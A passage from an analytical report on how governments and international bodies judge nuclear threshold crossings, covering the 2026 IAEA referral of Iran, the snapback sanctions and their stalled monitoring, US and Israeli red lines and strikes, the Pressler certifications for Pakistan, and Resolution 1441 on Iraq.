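The delay in referring Iran to the Security Council also mixed the original breach with a later dispute over inspectors' access. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA later that month. By September 2026 the urgent problem was no longer the old traces but the stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors had not seen for over a year. Baghaei told state television that the supposed non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli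 attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This cannot be true of the June 2025 finding, which came before the attacks, but it is a more serious argument about the access inspectors have lost since. A referral in June 2025 would have brought the original breach to the Council before the dispute over access began.

Iran and the four governments disagree about whether it can let inspectors in. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador to the IAEA as saying that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments replied that the IAEA had repeatedly found no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's president has since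 said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that access is partly a bargaining chip.

By the time the Board acted, its referral could trigger little new action. In 2006 the Security Council had responded to a referral by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and it then imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not. In 2026 most Council members considered those sanctions already back in force, and Russia and China could veto any new measures. The fifteen months were also longer than the one-year breakout time the negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted. A response that depended on this procedure would have arrived after a race for a bomb was over, though the procedure was never meant to stop one.

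### A vote to keep sanctions lifted

The UN sanctions on Iran had returned through the "snapback", a procedure that negotiators wrote into the 2015 nuclear deal and into Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal and lifted the earlier sanctions. The negotiators wanted to get around the veto. An ordinary sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. Russia or China could therefore have used a veto to protect Iran if it broke the deal.

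The snapback reversed the default. After a complaint, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If it passed no resolution, they would return. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, while the United States, the United Kingdom or France could guarantee it with one. The full procedure went as follows:

1. A party to the deal takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
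2. The foreign ministers have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The Joint Commission has 5 days to consider that opinion.
4. A party that is still dissatisfied, and believes that there has been "significant non-performance", notifies the Security Council. This starts a 30-day count.
5. If no member has proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
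6. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions apply again.

Without extensions, the process takes 65 days. That would have been fast enough when breakout time was one year, although sanctions take time to work. It is much too slow for a state that already has uranium enriched to 60 percent and the centrifuges to enrich it further.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, notified the Council on August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire on October 18. Their letter, summarized in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), cited an enriched uranium stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the deal's limit. The stockpile cap worked as a proxy here because no plausible measurement error could account for a factor of 40.

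The E3 had offered to extend the deal temporarily if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran had not taken up the offer. The 30-day countdown produced some movement on September 10, when the IAEA's Rafael Grossi announced that he and Iran had agreed on how to resume inspections. But the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

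South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, had introduced the required resolution on September 8. When the Council voted on September 19, four members supported keeping the sanctions lifted, nine opposed it and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned on September 28, or the evening of September 27 in New York.

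The same fifteen governments would probably have produced the opposite result under ordinary rules. If the nine that voted against sanctions relief had instead voted for new sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but Russia or China would have vetoed the resolution. The reversed default prevented that paralysis, as intended.

### Who is entitled to complain

Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015, and so accepted in advance that UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In September 2025 they joined Iran in calling the E3's use of this rule "null and void". Their objections did not depend on how much uranium Iran had. They argued that the E3 had sided with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the earlier steps of the dispute procedure.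 The E3 had opened that procedure in January 2020.

The expiry date made the disagreement worse. Paragraph 8 of Resolution 2231, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ends all the resolution's provisions ten years after the deal's adoption day. Russia and China hold that the snapback was invalid, so the resolution lapsed in October 2025, the sanctions ended for good, and the Council no longer has an Iranian nuclear issue to consider. The E3 and most other Council members reply that the snapback was valid and had already restored the older resolutions, so only the paragraphs suspending sanctions expired.

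The United States had met a similar objection in 2020. Two years after leaving the deal, it claimed it could still use the snapback and declared the UN sanctions restored. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, and almost no one treated the sanctions as restored. The written default rule was the same in 2020 and 2025, but in 2025 more governments accepted that the complaining states had the right to complain.

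Resolution 2231 named nobody to settle that question and left the complaining state to judge for itself whether Iran's violations were significant. An independent arbiter might have made the result harder to reject, but could also have stalled the process. The design made a missed breach less likely but a false alarm more likely, since a single hostile participant could have brought the sanctions back on thin evidence. This weakness mattered less in 2025 because the evidence was strong.

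Snapback is also hard to reverse. The sanctions returned because the Council did not agree to keep them lifted, and lifting them again takes an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Iran therefore cannot be sure that complying would bring relief, so it has less reason to comply than it did during the 30-day period.

### Sanctions without monitors

The restored resolutions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles. They also require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Governments that accepted the snapback could apply these measures immediately, and the European Union reinstated its own sanctions within days. Russia and China consider the measures void. VOA, the American state broadcaster, quotes a US ambassador as saying that Russia violated one of the resolutions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

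The Security Council would normally watch for such violations through two bodies, and Russia and China have been able to obstruct both. One is the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, which works by consensus. The Council could not agree on a chair for it. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that Russia and China opposed an American request to update the sanctions list in April and rejected the UN's proposed experts. The dispute also kept the Council from choosing the heads of its other committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, by Massoud (2026), reported in August that these posts were still unfilled.

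A majority can still hold meetings, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Russia demanded such a vote in March 2026, when the United States convened a briefing on the committee's work, and lost 11 to 2. It lost another in June by the same margin. But the majority could not make the committee approve a report.

The other body is a panel of experts that investigates violations. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the panel, unlike the committee, has a fixed term. The snapback revived it in 2025 for one year, and extending it required an ordinary resolution. On September 17, 2026, eleven members voted for the extension, but Russia and China vetoed it. The veto ended the panel before it had begun work, because the Council had never approved any of its members. The IAEA Board had referred Iran to the Council eight days before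 the veto.

Some of this was avoidable. The snapback reversed the default for the sanctions but left the bodies that monitor them under the old rules. Its drafters could have let the panel continue for as long as the sanctions did, and allowed the UN Secretary-General to appoint its members without the Council's approval. Russia and China might not have accepted this in 2015, and it would not have made them enforce sanctions they consider illegal, but the panel would at least have reported on violations.

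Discussing the veto in the General Assembly, China's representative blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal, the "maximum pressure" campaign that followed, and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Council met in October to discuss the Board's referral, but Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026).

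France, which held the Council presidency in September, said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) describes one possibility, a monitoring team outside the UN that would include France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments set up such a team for North Korea after Russia vetoed the UN's panel in 2024. Russia could not veto a team like this, but all its members would come from countries that already accept the sanctions, which would give Russia and China an easy reason to dismiss its findings.

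## Red lines and strikes on Iran, 2012 to 2026

The United States and Israel each set their own red line for Iran in 2012, and together they bombed the country in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Both times they decided for themselves that Iran had gone too far, rather than leaving that decision to the IAEA Board or the Security Council.

### Two lines for one program

In September 2012 President Obama said that "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon". The same month, at the UN General Assembly, Prime Minister Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. His limit was a nuclear weapons *capability*, which Hymans and Gratias describe as enough material and know-how to build a bomb within a few weeks. Israeli officials then put the limit at 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, which they thought Iran could reach by the following spring. In the United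 States, Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney also adopted the capability line in 2012, and 74 senators endorsed it in a letter to Obama that December.

The Israeli figure makes most sense as a weight of uranium hexafluoride gas. That much gas contains about 162 kilograms of uranium, slightly more than the 150 kilograms needed to produce one significant quantity enriched to 90 percent. So the red line was roughly one bomb's worth of material that still needed the last stage of enrichment.

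Obama's line depended on American or Israeli intelligence noticing Iran turning material into a weapon early enough to stop it. Netanyahu's line allowed for the possibility that they would not. Israel could also destroy less than the United States could. Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the program would soon enter a "zone of immunity" where Israeli bombs could no longer do enough damage. The United States had heavier bombs and could wait longer. Because Israel's threat would stop working sooner, Israel had a reason to choose an earlier proxy even if both governments read the intelligence the same way.

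Obama's officials did not say publicly what would count as acquiring a weapon. Tandler (2012), in *The Thin Red Line*, found one technical marker in their statements. The director of the CIA and the director of national intelligence had both told the Senate that enrichment to 90 percent would be a good indicator. She inferred that Washington would tolerate much activity below that level, including new enrichment sites, larger stocks and perhaps some work on warheads.

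Tandler also compared this threat with a plainer one about the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. When Iran talked of closing the strait, General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the United States would "take action and reopen the strait". But he said that American determination to prevent an Iranian bomb "doesn't mean dropping bombs necessarily". An Iranian official could reasonably have concluded that the nuclear threat was weaker.

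### How Iran stayed below 240 kilograms

The IAEA's quarterly reports from 2012 and 2013 show what Iran did with its 20 percent uranium. The weights are of hexafluoride.

| IAEA report | Produced to date | Still stored as gas | Growth of the stored stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg | 44 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg | 32 kg |
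| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 15 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg | 4 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg | 10 kg |

Iran kept producing about 45 kilograms of enriched uranium gas a quarter, but its stockpile grew more and more slowly because it was turning much of the gas into uranium oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Iran would have had to turn the oxide back into gas before enriching it further, which takes time and would have been hard to hide from inspectors.

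It is unclear whether the red line caused this. Iran had taken nearly 100 kilograms out of the stock before Netanyahu's speech, and the reactor needed fuel. But Iran converted almost nothing between the August and November reports of 2012, then resumed and sped up as the stock approached the limit. It looks as if the government was deliberately keeping the stock below the limit, though the figures are also consistent with a program that simply wanted fuel.

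Iran meanwhile installed more centrifuges, which the 240-kilogram threshold did not cover. Between August 2012 and November 2013 the total rose from roughly 11,000 to about 19,000, including about 1,000 of a more powerful type. Running them all would have let Iran enrich a given stock to weapons grade much sooner, so 240 kilograms would have been more dangerous in late 2013 than when Israeli officials chose that figure. The episode ended in November 2013 with an interim agreement under which Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and agreed to dilute or convert its stock of that material.

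### The two lines against Altman's four weaknesses

Altman's four weaknesses (arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable and incomplete) apply very unevenly to the two lines. Netanyahu's line was easy to verify, because inspectors regularly weighed the stock and Iran knew the result. It was arbitrary because 241 kilograms is hardly worse than 239, although the figure did correspond to a bomb's worth of material. In practice Iran approached the line gradually but did not cross it in small steps, although Altman's argument might lead one to expect that it would.

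The 240-kilogram threshold was imprecise because it was unclear whether oxide counted as well as gas. Iran had passed it by February 2013 if both counted, but never held that much as gas alone.

But later events showed that the most serious weakness of Netanyahu's number was that it left out uranium enriched above 20 percent. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. According to the IAEA, when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, Iran had 184.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent. That was comfortably below Netanyahu's number if measured as uranium, but slightly above it if measured as hexafluoride, which would weigh about 272 kilograms. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, which was more dangerous and enough for about ten bombs.

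Obama's line had nearly the opposite faults. It was not arbitrary, since a bomb differs greatly from anything short of one and the line covered every route to a bomb. But it was imprecise, and warhead construction was difficult to verify. Tandler warned in 2012 that Iran might move in small steps to the verge of a weapon, at which point doubts about intelligence and warning time could make prevention look unreliable. Enrichment to 60 percent fits that warning closely, since it lies between the 20 percent Iran had already reached and the 90 percent American officials had named. Inspectors never reported a stock at 90 percent, so Iran may have respected the American line while making it less useful.

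### June 2025: the same uranium, two estimates

Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and that in recent months it had taken steps it had never taken before to turn the uranium into weapons. He estimated that Iran could have a bomb in a few months to a year. Israel's defense minister called the attack pre-emptive. In this report's terms it was preventive, because the danger Netanyahu described was a weapon that Iran did not yet have.

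The dispute was about whether Iran was building a weapon, and hardly anyone disputed the facts about its uranium. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The IAEA reported on May 31 that it had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared, structured nuclear program, but that it could not give an assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful. During the bombing, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, repeated that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

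These statements can all be true at once, because a state can have enough material for nine bombs, be a few months from a crude device, and not have decided to build one. If Israel had secret evidence of new weapons work, there would be a real disagreement about facts, but outsiders could not check the evidence.

President Trump resolved the disagreement by setting aside his own agency's judgment. Asked on June 17 about Gabbard's testimony, he said that he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a weapon. Three days later Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce one "within weeks to months" if it decided to finish the assembly. Her March testimony had described what Iran was doing, so this statement about what it could do did not contradict it. The shift in focus from Iran's actions to its capability moved American policy most of the way from Obama's red line to Netanyahu's,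 without any new finding about Iran. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, using their heaviest conventional bombs against Fordow, and the fighting stopped on June 24.

A deadline and a lower risk to Israel probably also influenced the timing. Trump had given Iran 60 days to make a deal, and when Israel attacked, he pointed out that it was day 61. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran counted on for retaliation. In the formula *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*), this reduces *F*, the harm from a false alarm. If a missed crossing had been four times as harmful as a false alarm, Israel would have needed a probability of 20 percent to act. Halving the harm from a false alarm would lower that to 11 percent. A government that judges for itself can therefore reach its threshold for action without any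 change in its rival's program.

### The 2026 campaign

The second campaign began with much less information. On February 27, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported that inspectors had not entered any of Iran's enrichment plants since the first attacks. Satellite pictures showed activity at the damaged plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not tell what it was for. Grossi had attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on February 17 and 26, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28.

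Trump accused Iran of trying to rebuild its nuclear program and of developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Preventing a nuclear weapon was only part of the stated purpose, as Shafaq News also notes, and the missile threat would have remained even if inspectors had accounted for all the uranium. American intelligence agencies had apparently not changed their view of Iran's intentions. Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace* cites a June 2026 CBS News report that the agencies did not believe Iran had a nuclear weapon or had sought one, and thought it had wanted to be at the threshold of having one; Israeli intelligence disagreed.

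The campaign resembles the dangerous case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a government that cannot see its rival's investment strikes without conclusive evidence. In the model, the uncertainty arises because the rival hides its work, whereas the first round of strikes on Iran had helped create the uncertainty that preceded the second.

By early June the war was in its fourth month, a fragile ceasefire was in place, Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz and the United States was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). On June 17 Trump signed an initial agreement that, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely.

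The agreement did not settle the dispute. In late July Trump again threatened to bomb bridges, power plants and Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, if Iran did not make a deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Cites 'Good' Talks on Iran, Reiterates Threat to Hit Targets* (2026). In September American and Iranian officials communicated through mediators in New York, which CNA's *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions* (2026) describes as their first talks in months. By November 21 the negotiations had stalled over the enriched uranium, and mediators were warning of renewed conflict, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). On November 26 Trump said that Iran still had a chance to reach a deal, but that Pickaxe Mountain would be a target if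 it did not (The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*).

In 2012, Obama and Netanyahu named something that Iran must not acquire, whereas Trump now threatens strikes if the two sides fail to agree. Iran cannot prevent that failure through restraint alone, because Washington also has to accept the terms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on October 31 that Trump had set no deadline for the talks and had not decided whether to resume strikes, according to i24NEWS's *Trump says Iran talks progressing, singles out Pickaxe Mountain as potential target* (2026). This gives Trump great freedom but leaves Iran with little idea of what would keep it safe.

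### What inspectors can no longer see

Each campaign reduced what inspectors could reach.

| Period | Where inspectors went | Uranium enriched to 60 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just before June 13, 2025 | Declared sites, including three enrichment plants | 440.9 kg, of which they had verified 432.9 kg |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 12 undamaged facilities, at least once each; no bombed site | Not verified |
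| Since February 28, 2026 | The Bushehr power plant | Not verified |

Before the attacks, therefore, the IAEA was relying on estimates for only 8 kilograms of this material. Now it cannot verify any of it. In June 2026 the IAEA told its members that it could provide no information on the "size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It has also lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors build on earlier measurements, so they cannot simply resume the old count if they return.

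The underground sites are the hardest to assess. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the tunnels. The agency asked to inspect, and Iran refused. Inspectors had arranged to visit Iran's newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, but cancelled because the bombing began that day. Reuters reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels.

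The bombing caused only part of this loss. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so the IAEA already had no reliable count of Iran's centrifuges. After the first attacks, the agency withdrew its staff for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. The September 2025 agreement on resuming inspections lasted until November 20, when Iran declared it terminated on the same day that the IAEA Board demanded information about the uranium.

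Iran says inspections cannot return to normal while it is under threat. In November 2026, the Associated Press reports, it cited Trump's public threats against its nuclear facilities. Grossi had answered a similar letter in February that a state's duty to cooperate cannot depend on the removal of "perceived threats". He is probably right about the law, but Iran also has a practical reason to fear inspections, because an attacker might learn where the uranium is from a report to the IAEA.

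### Did the strikes work?

One reading is that force set the program back. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment. Iran had spent many years building those plants, and no one has shown that it has a bomb. Supporters of the strikes can also argue that inspections had not stopped Iran from accumulating enriched uranium.

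The other reading is that the strikes destroyed the wrong thing. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of the 60 percent uranium is intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That uranium needs little more enrichment to reach 90 percent, so a hidden plant with a tenth of the centrifuges the 2015 deal allowed could produce one bomb's worth in less than eight weeks. Iran would still have to make the warhead, but inspectors have lost track of the uranium, which was the part they could measure.

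Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 led to a similar argument. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack may have sped up a covert weapons program, because Saddam Hussein then gave more money and staff to an effort that had lacked direction. Defenders of the strike reply that he already wanted a bomb, the attack removed a possible source of plutonium, and Iraq still had no weapon when it went to war in 1991.

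The strikes almost certainly both reduced how much uranium Iran can enrich and made it much harder for anyone to know how close it is to a bomb. The setback may be worth the lost information to a government that is willing to bomb again whenever it becomes suspicious. The result is worse for governments that want a trigger others will accept, because they need a measurement that people outside the alliance will believe.

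The strikes also weakened a proxy that had worked against North Korea in 1993, the refusal to admit inspectors. Refusal is informative only if honest states rarely refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state is secretly building a bomb, and that a cheating state refuses inspectors 90 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent. A refusal then raises the probability of cheating to 50 percent. If the state has been bombed and fears that inspections will guide the next attack, even an honest government might refuse 60 percent of the time, and a refusal would then raise the probability to only about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but under most plausible assumptions a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating after an attack.

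The United States has turned to other sources. It recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA, according to the Associated Press. An informant might reveal a hidden plant or the location of the uranium. But a government cannot easily show an informant's evidence to the Security Council, and a rival can dismiss it more easily than the inspectors' measurements.

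The lack of a count would also complicate any agreement. If Iran accepted the June 2026 terms and presented 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent for dilution, the other 140.9 kilograms, enough for nearly three bombs, might be under rubble at Isfahan, lost in the bombing, or hidden. Iran might be unable to prove that it had hidden none of it, even if that were true.

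## Governments judging their own case: Pakistan 1985 to 1990 and Iraq 2002 to 2003

A government that decides for itself whether someone has crossed a threshold may have reasons to prefer one answer. In the late 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and its presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb while their officials watched it build the means to make one. In 2003 American and British leaders were ready to invade Iraq, and they took gaps in Iraq's records as signs of weapons it no longer had.

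### A yearly certificate

The Symington amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the NPT that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter used it to suspend aid to Pakistan in 1979, after the discovery of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. Supplies for the Afghan resistance went through Pakistan, so in 1981 the Reagan administration persuaded Congress to waive the amendment for five years. The Congressional Research Service puts American aid to Pakistan in the 1980s at about $600 million a year.

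In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted the president to certify that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies won a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The amendment cut off most aid unless the president certified each year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would "reduce significantly the risk" that it would possess one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* points out that the first condition is a matter of fact and the second a matter of judgment.

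The default rule was strict on paper, because aid stopped if the president did nothing, much as inaction brought back the UN sanctions on Iran under the snapback. But the president was the person who most wanted the aid to continue, and he could sign the certification without anyone's agreement.

### What Washington knew

In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told him the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" that Pakistani agents were having parts for nuclear weapons made abroad. Zia denied it. Walters came away thinking Zia was either badly informed or the "most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met".

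That December Reagan told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, break international safeguards, or separate plutonium outside them. In September 1984 he added a 5 percent limit on uranium enrichment. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes an argument over the wording. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, because vaguer language might lead Zia to expect aid even if he stockpiled weapons. In his letter, Reagan wrote only that higher enrichment would have "the same significance" as the other forbidden steps. Zia did not mention the 5 percent limit in his reply.

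Pakistan went past it. The table sets the main findings in the declassified records against the certificates.

| Year | What American officials had found | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Pakistan was enriching uranium to a level usable in bombs, and Kahuta at full capacity could supply several a year | Reagan, October |
| 1987 | Enrichment at Kahuta had passed 90 percent, and Pakistani agents had tried to buy centrifuge steel and beryllium in the United States | Reagan, December |
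| 1988 | A State Department memorandum had concluded that the buying network depended on government approval and funding | Reagan, November |
| 1989 | Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines | Bush |

The finding on Kahuta comes from a State Department briefing book of July 1986, which nevertheless gave the department's assessment that Pakistan "does not possess a device". Officials had some contrary evidence. In December 1985 the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on a source's claim that Pakistan had produced a weapon that October with Chinese help, but was still trying to confirm it.

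Pakistan's eligibility for aid therefore depended on the meaning of "possess". Levite and Dalton distinguish three stages beyond the nuclear threshold: having the separate components of a crude device, having finished cores and explosive packages that are stored apart, and having assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft. The amendment did not specify which stage counted as possession. *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan, 1987) repeated the statutory wording without defining it, and Reagan's 1988 certificate is identical in substance. If only an assembled device counted, Pakistan could make every part of a bomb and still qualify for aid. That reading was at least arguable in law, since Congress had rejected Glenn's wording, which would have covered development.

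Some officials judged Pakistan's progress by a political standard. In spring 1987 the assistant secretary of state responsible for the region warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross without violating "his pledge not to embarrass the President". Dawn reports that Richard Barlow, who had monitored Pakistan's program for the CIA, claims he later lost a Pentagon job for objecting that officials were lying to Congress about it.

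India had the opposite stake and a different estimate. In the summer of 1984, American analysts thought Pakistan would need at least two years to produce enough fissile material for a weapon. According to a CIA memorandum that Burr published, Indian leaders believed Pakistan already had enough, and the agency thought India might strike soon.

### Why a waiver can keep a finding honest

A second law let the president admit the facts and continue the aid. The Solarz amendment, also from 1985, cut off aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to obtain American goods for a nuclear bomb. In July 1987 customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy a special steel used in centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the resulting dispute.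 Stephen Solarz, the congressman who sponsored the law, argued that the president had to act once most of the evidence pointed to a violation. Lawyers at the State and Justice Departments wanted the president to have as much discretion as possible, and considered whether he could wait for the criminal trial.

A jury convicted Pervez on December 17, 1987. Reagan signed the Pressler certificate the same day, although Adelman had asked him to withhold it as leverage. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Clear Path for Aid to Pakistan* had reported in November that the administration planned to certify so that a six-year, $4 billion aid program could go ahead.

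In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment and immediately waived it on national security grounds. The waiver spared Pakistan the penalty and aid continued, but the government had officially accepted that Pakistan had broken the law. The Pressler Amendment had no such waiver, so the only way to continue aid was to certify that Pakistan had no device. Without a waiver, a government that is unwilling to impose the penalty has a strong reason to change the finding instead.

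A smaller penalty might also have helped. Congressman James Leach thought the Solarz amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was almost inevitable, and suggested cutting only part of the aid. Reagan might still have waived a partial cut, but he would have had less reason to.

### Why certification stopped in 1990

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. President Bush certified Pakistan once more that year, but in October 1990 he did not, and most aid stopped. Under the amendment, the absence of a certificate was enough to stop aid, so Bush did not have to announce that Pakistan had a bomb. Pressler told the Senate in 1995 that 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995).

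Pakistan's nuclear program had changed, as had the war. A British diplomatic document from after the aid cutoff, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), records talks in Islamabad with Bartholomew, a senior American official. The United States had set three conditions for resuming certification. Pakistan said it had met two by ceasing to produce highly enriched uranium and to convert the material into metal. It refused the third, which was to destroy its nuclear cores and other bomb components, and cited domestic politics. Bartholomew replied that the president could not sign the certification while Pakistan still had cores.

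By then, unassembled cores were enough to count as possession. New intelligence arrived and Washington's need for Pakistan declined within about two years of each other, so it is hard to know how much each explains the change. The earlier certificates make Washington's declining need difficult to dismiss as an explanation.

### Did the law restrain Pakistan?

In its January 1988 waiver statement, the White House acknowledged problems but cited "crucial nonproliferation criteria which Pakistan continues to honor" (Reagan Library 1988). Reagan's defenders could add that Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998. If a test is the marker of a nuclear weapon state, as Hymans and Gratias propose, all the certificates were true. The threat of losing aid gave Pakistan a reason to avoid the most visible steps, and the cutoff apparently led it to halt some production.

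Critics answer that the certificates did little to restrain the most important parts of Pakistan's nuclear program. Pakistan enriched uranium to weapons grade while receiving aid, and Adelman had warned in 1986 that Zia would conclude he could "lie to us with impunity". A speaker in a 1995 Senate debate, published by GovInfo, said that the amendment had not worked and that it punished only one side of the arms race between India and Pakistan. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* dates Pakistan's basic explosive capability to 1987 and argues that this capability emboldened the country to back an insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir from 1989. Pakistan had other motives for backing the insurgency, but if the argument is even partly right, missing the threshold crossing had harmful consequences within two years.

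The law probably restrained assembly and testing for a time. It did much less to limit the uranium, which takes longest to produce and which Pakistan kept after the aid ended.

### Resolution 1441 and the second vote

The dispute over Iraq began with the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to prove to inspectors that it had done so. Inspectors left in 1998 with many questions unanswered. On November 8, 2002, the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which sent them back.

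Three phrases in the resolution mattered most. The Council decided that Iraq was already in "material breach", a violation serious enough, in the American and British view, to undo the ceasefire. It gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, starting with a full declaration of its weapons programs within 30 days. It also recalled its warnings of "serious consequences" if violations continued. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach, to be "reported to the Council for assessment". The resolution did not specify what should follow the assessment.

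The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", according to the United Nations' *U.S. Explanation of Vote*. The United Nations account of the meeting records that France welcomed what it called a two-stage approach. China said that the Council would take a position only after a report from the inspectors, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. On China's reading, the inspectors controlled when the question came up, but Negroponte had said that a member state could also report a breach, which would allow the United States to raise it without them.

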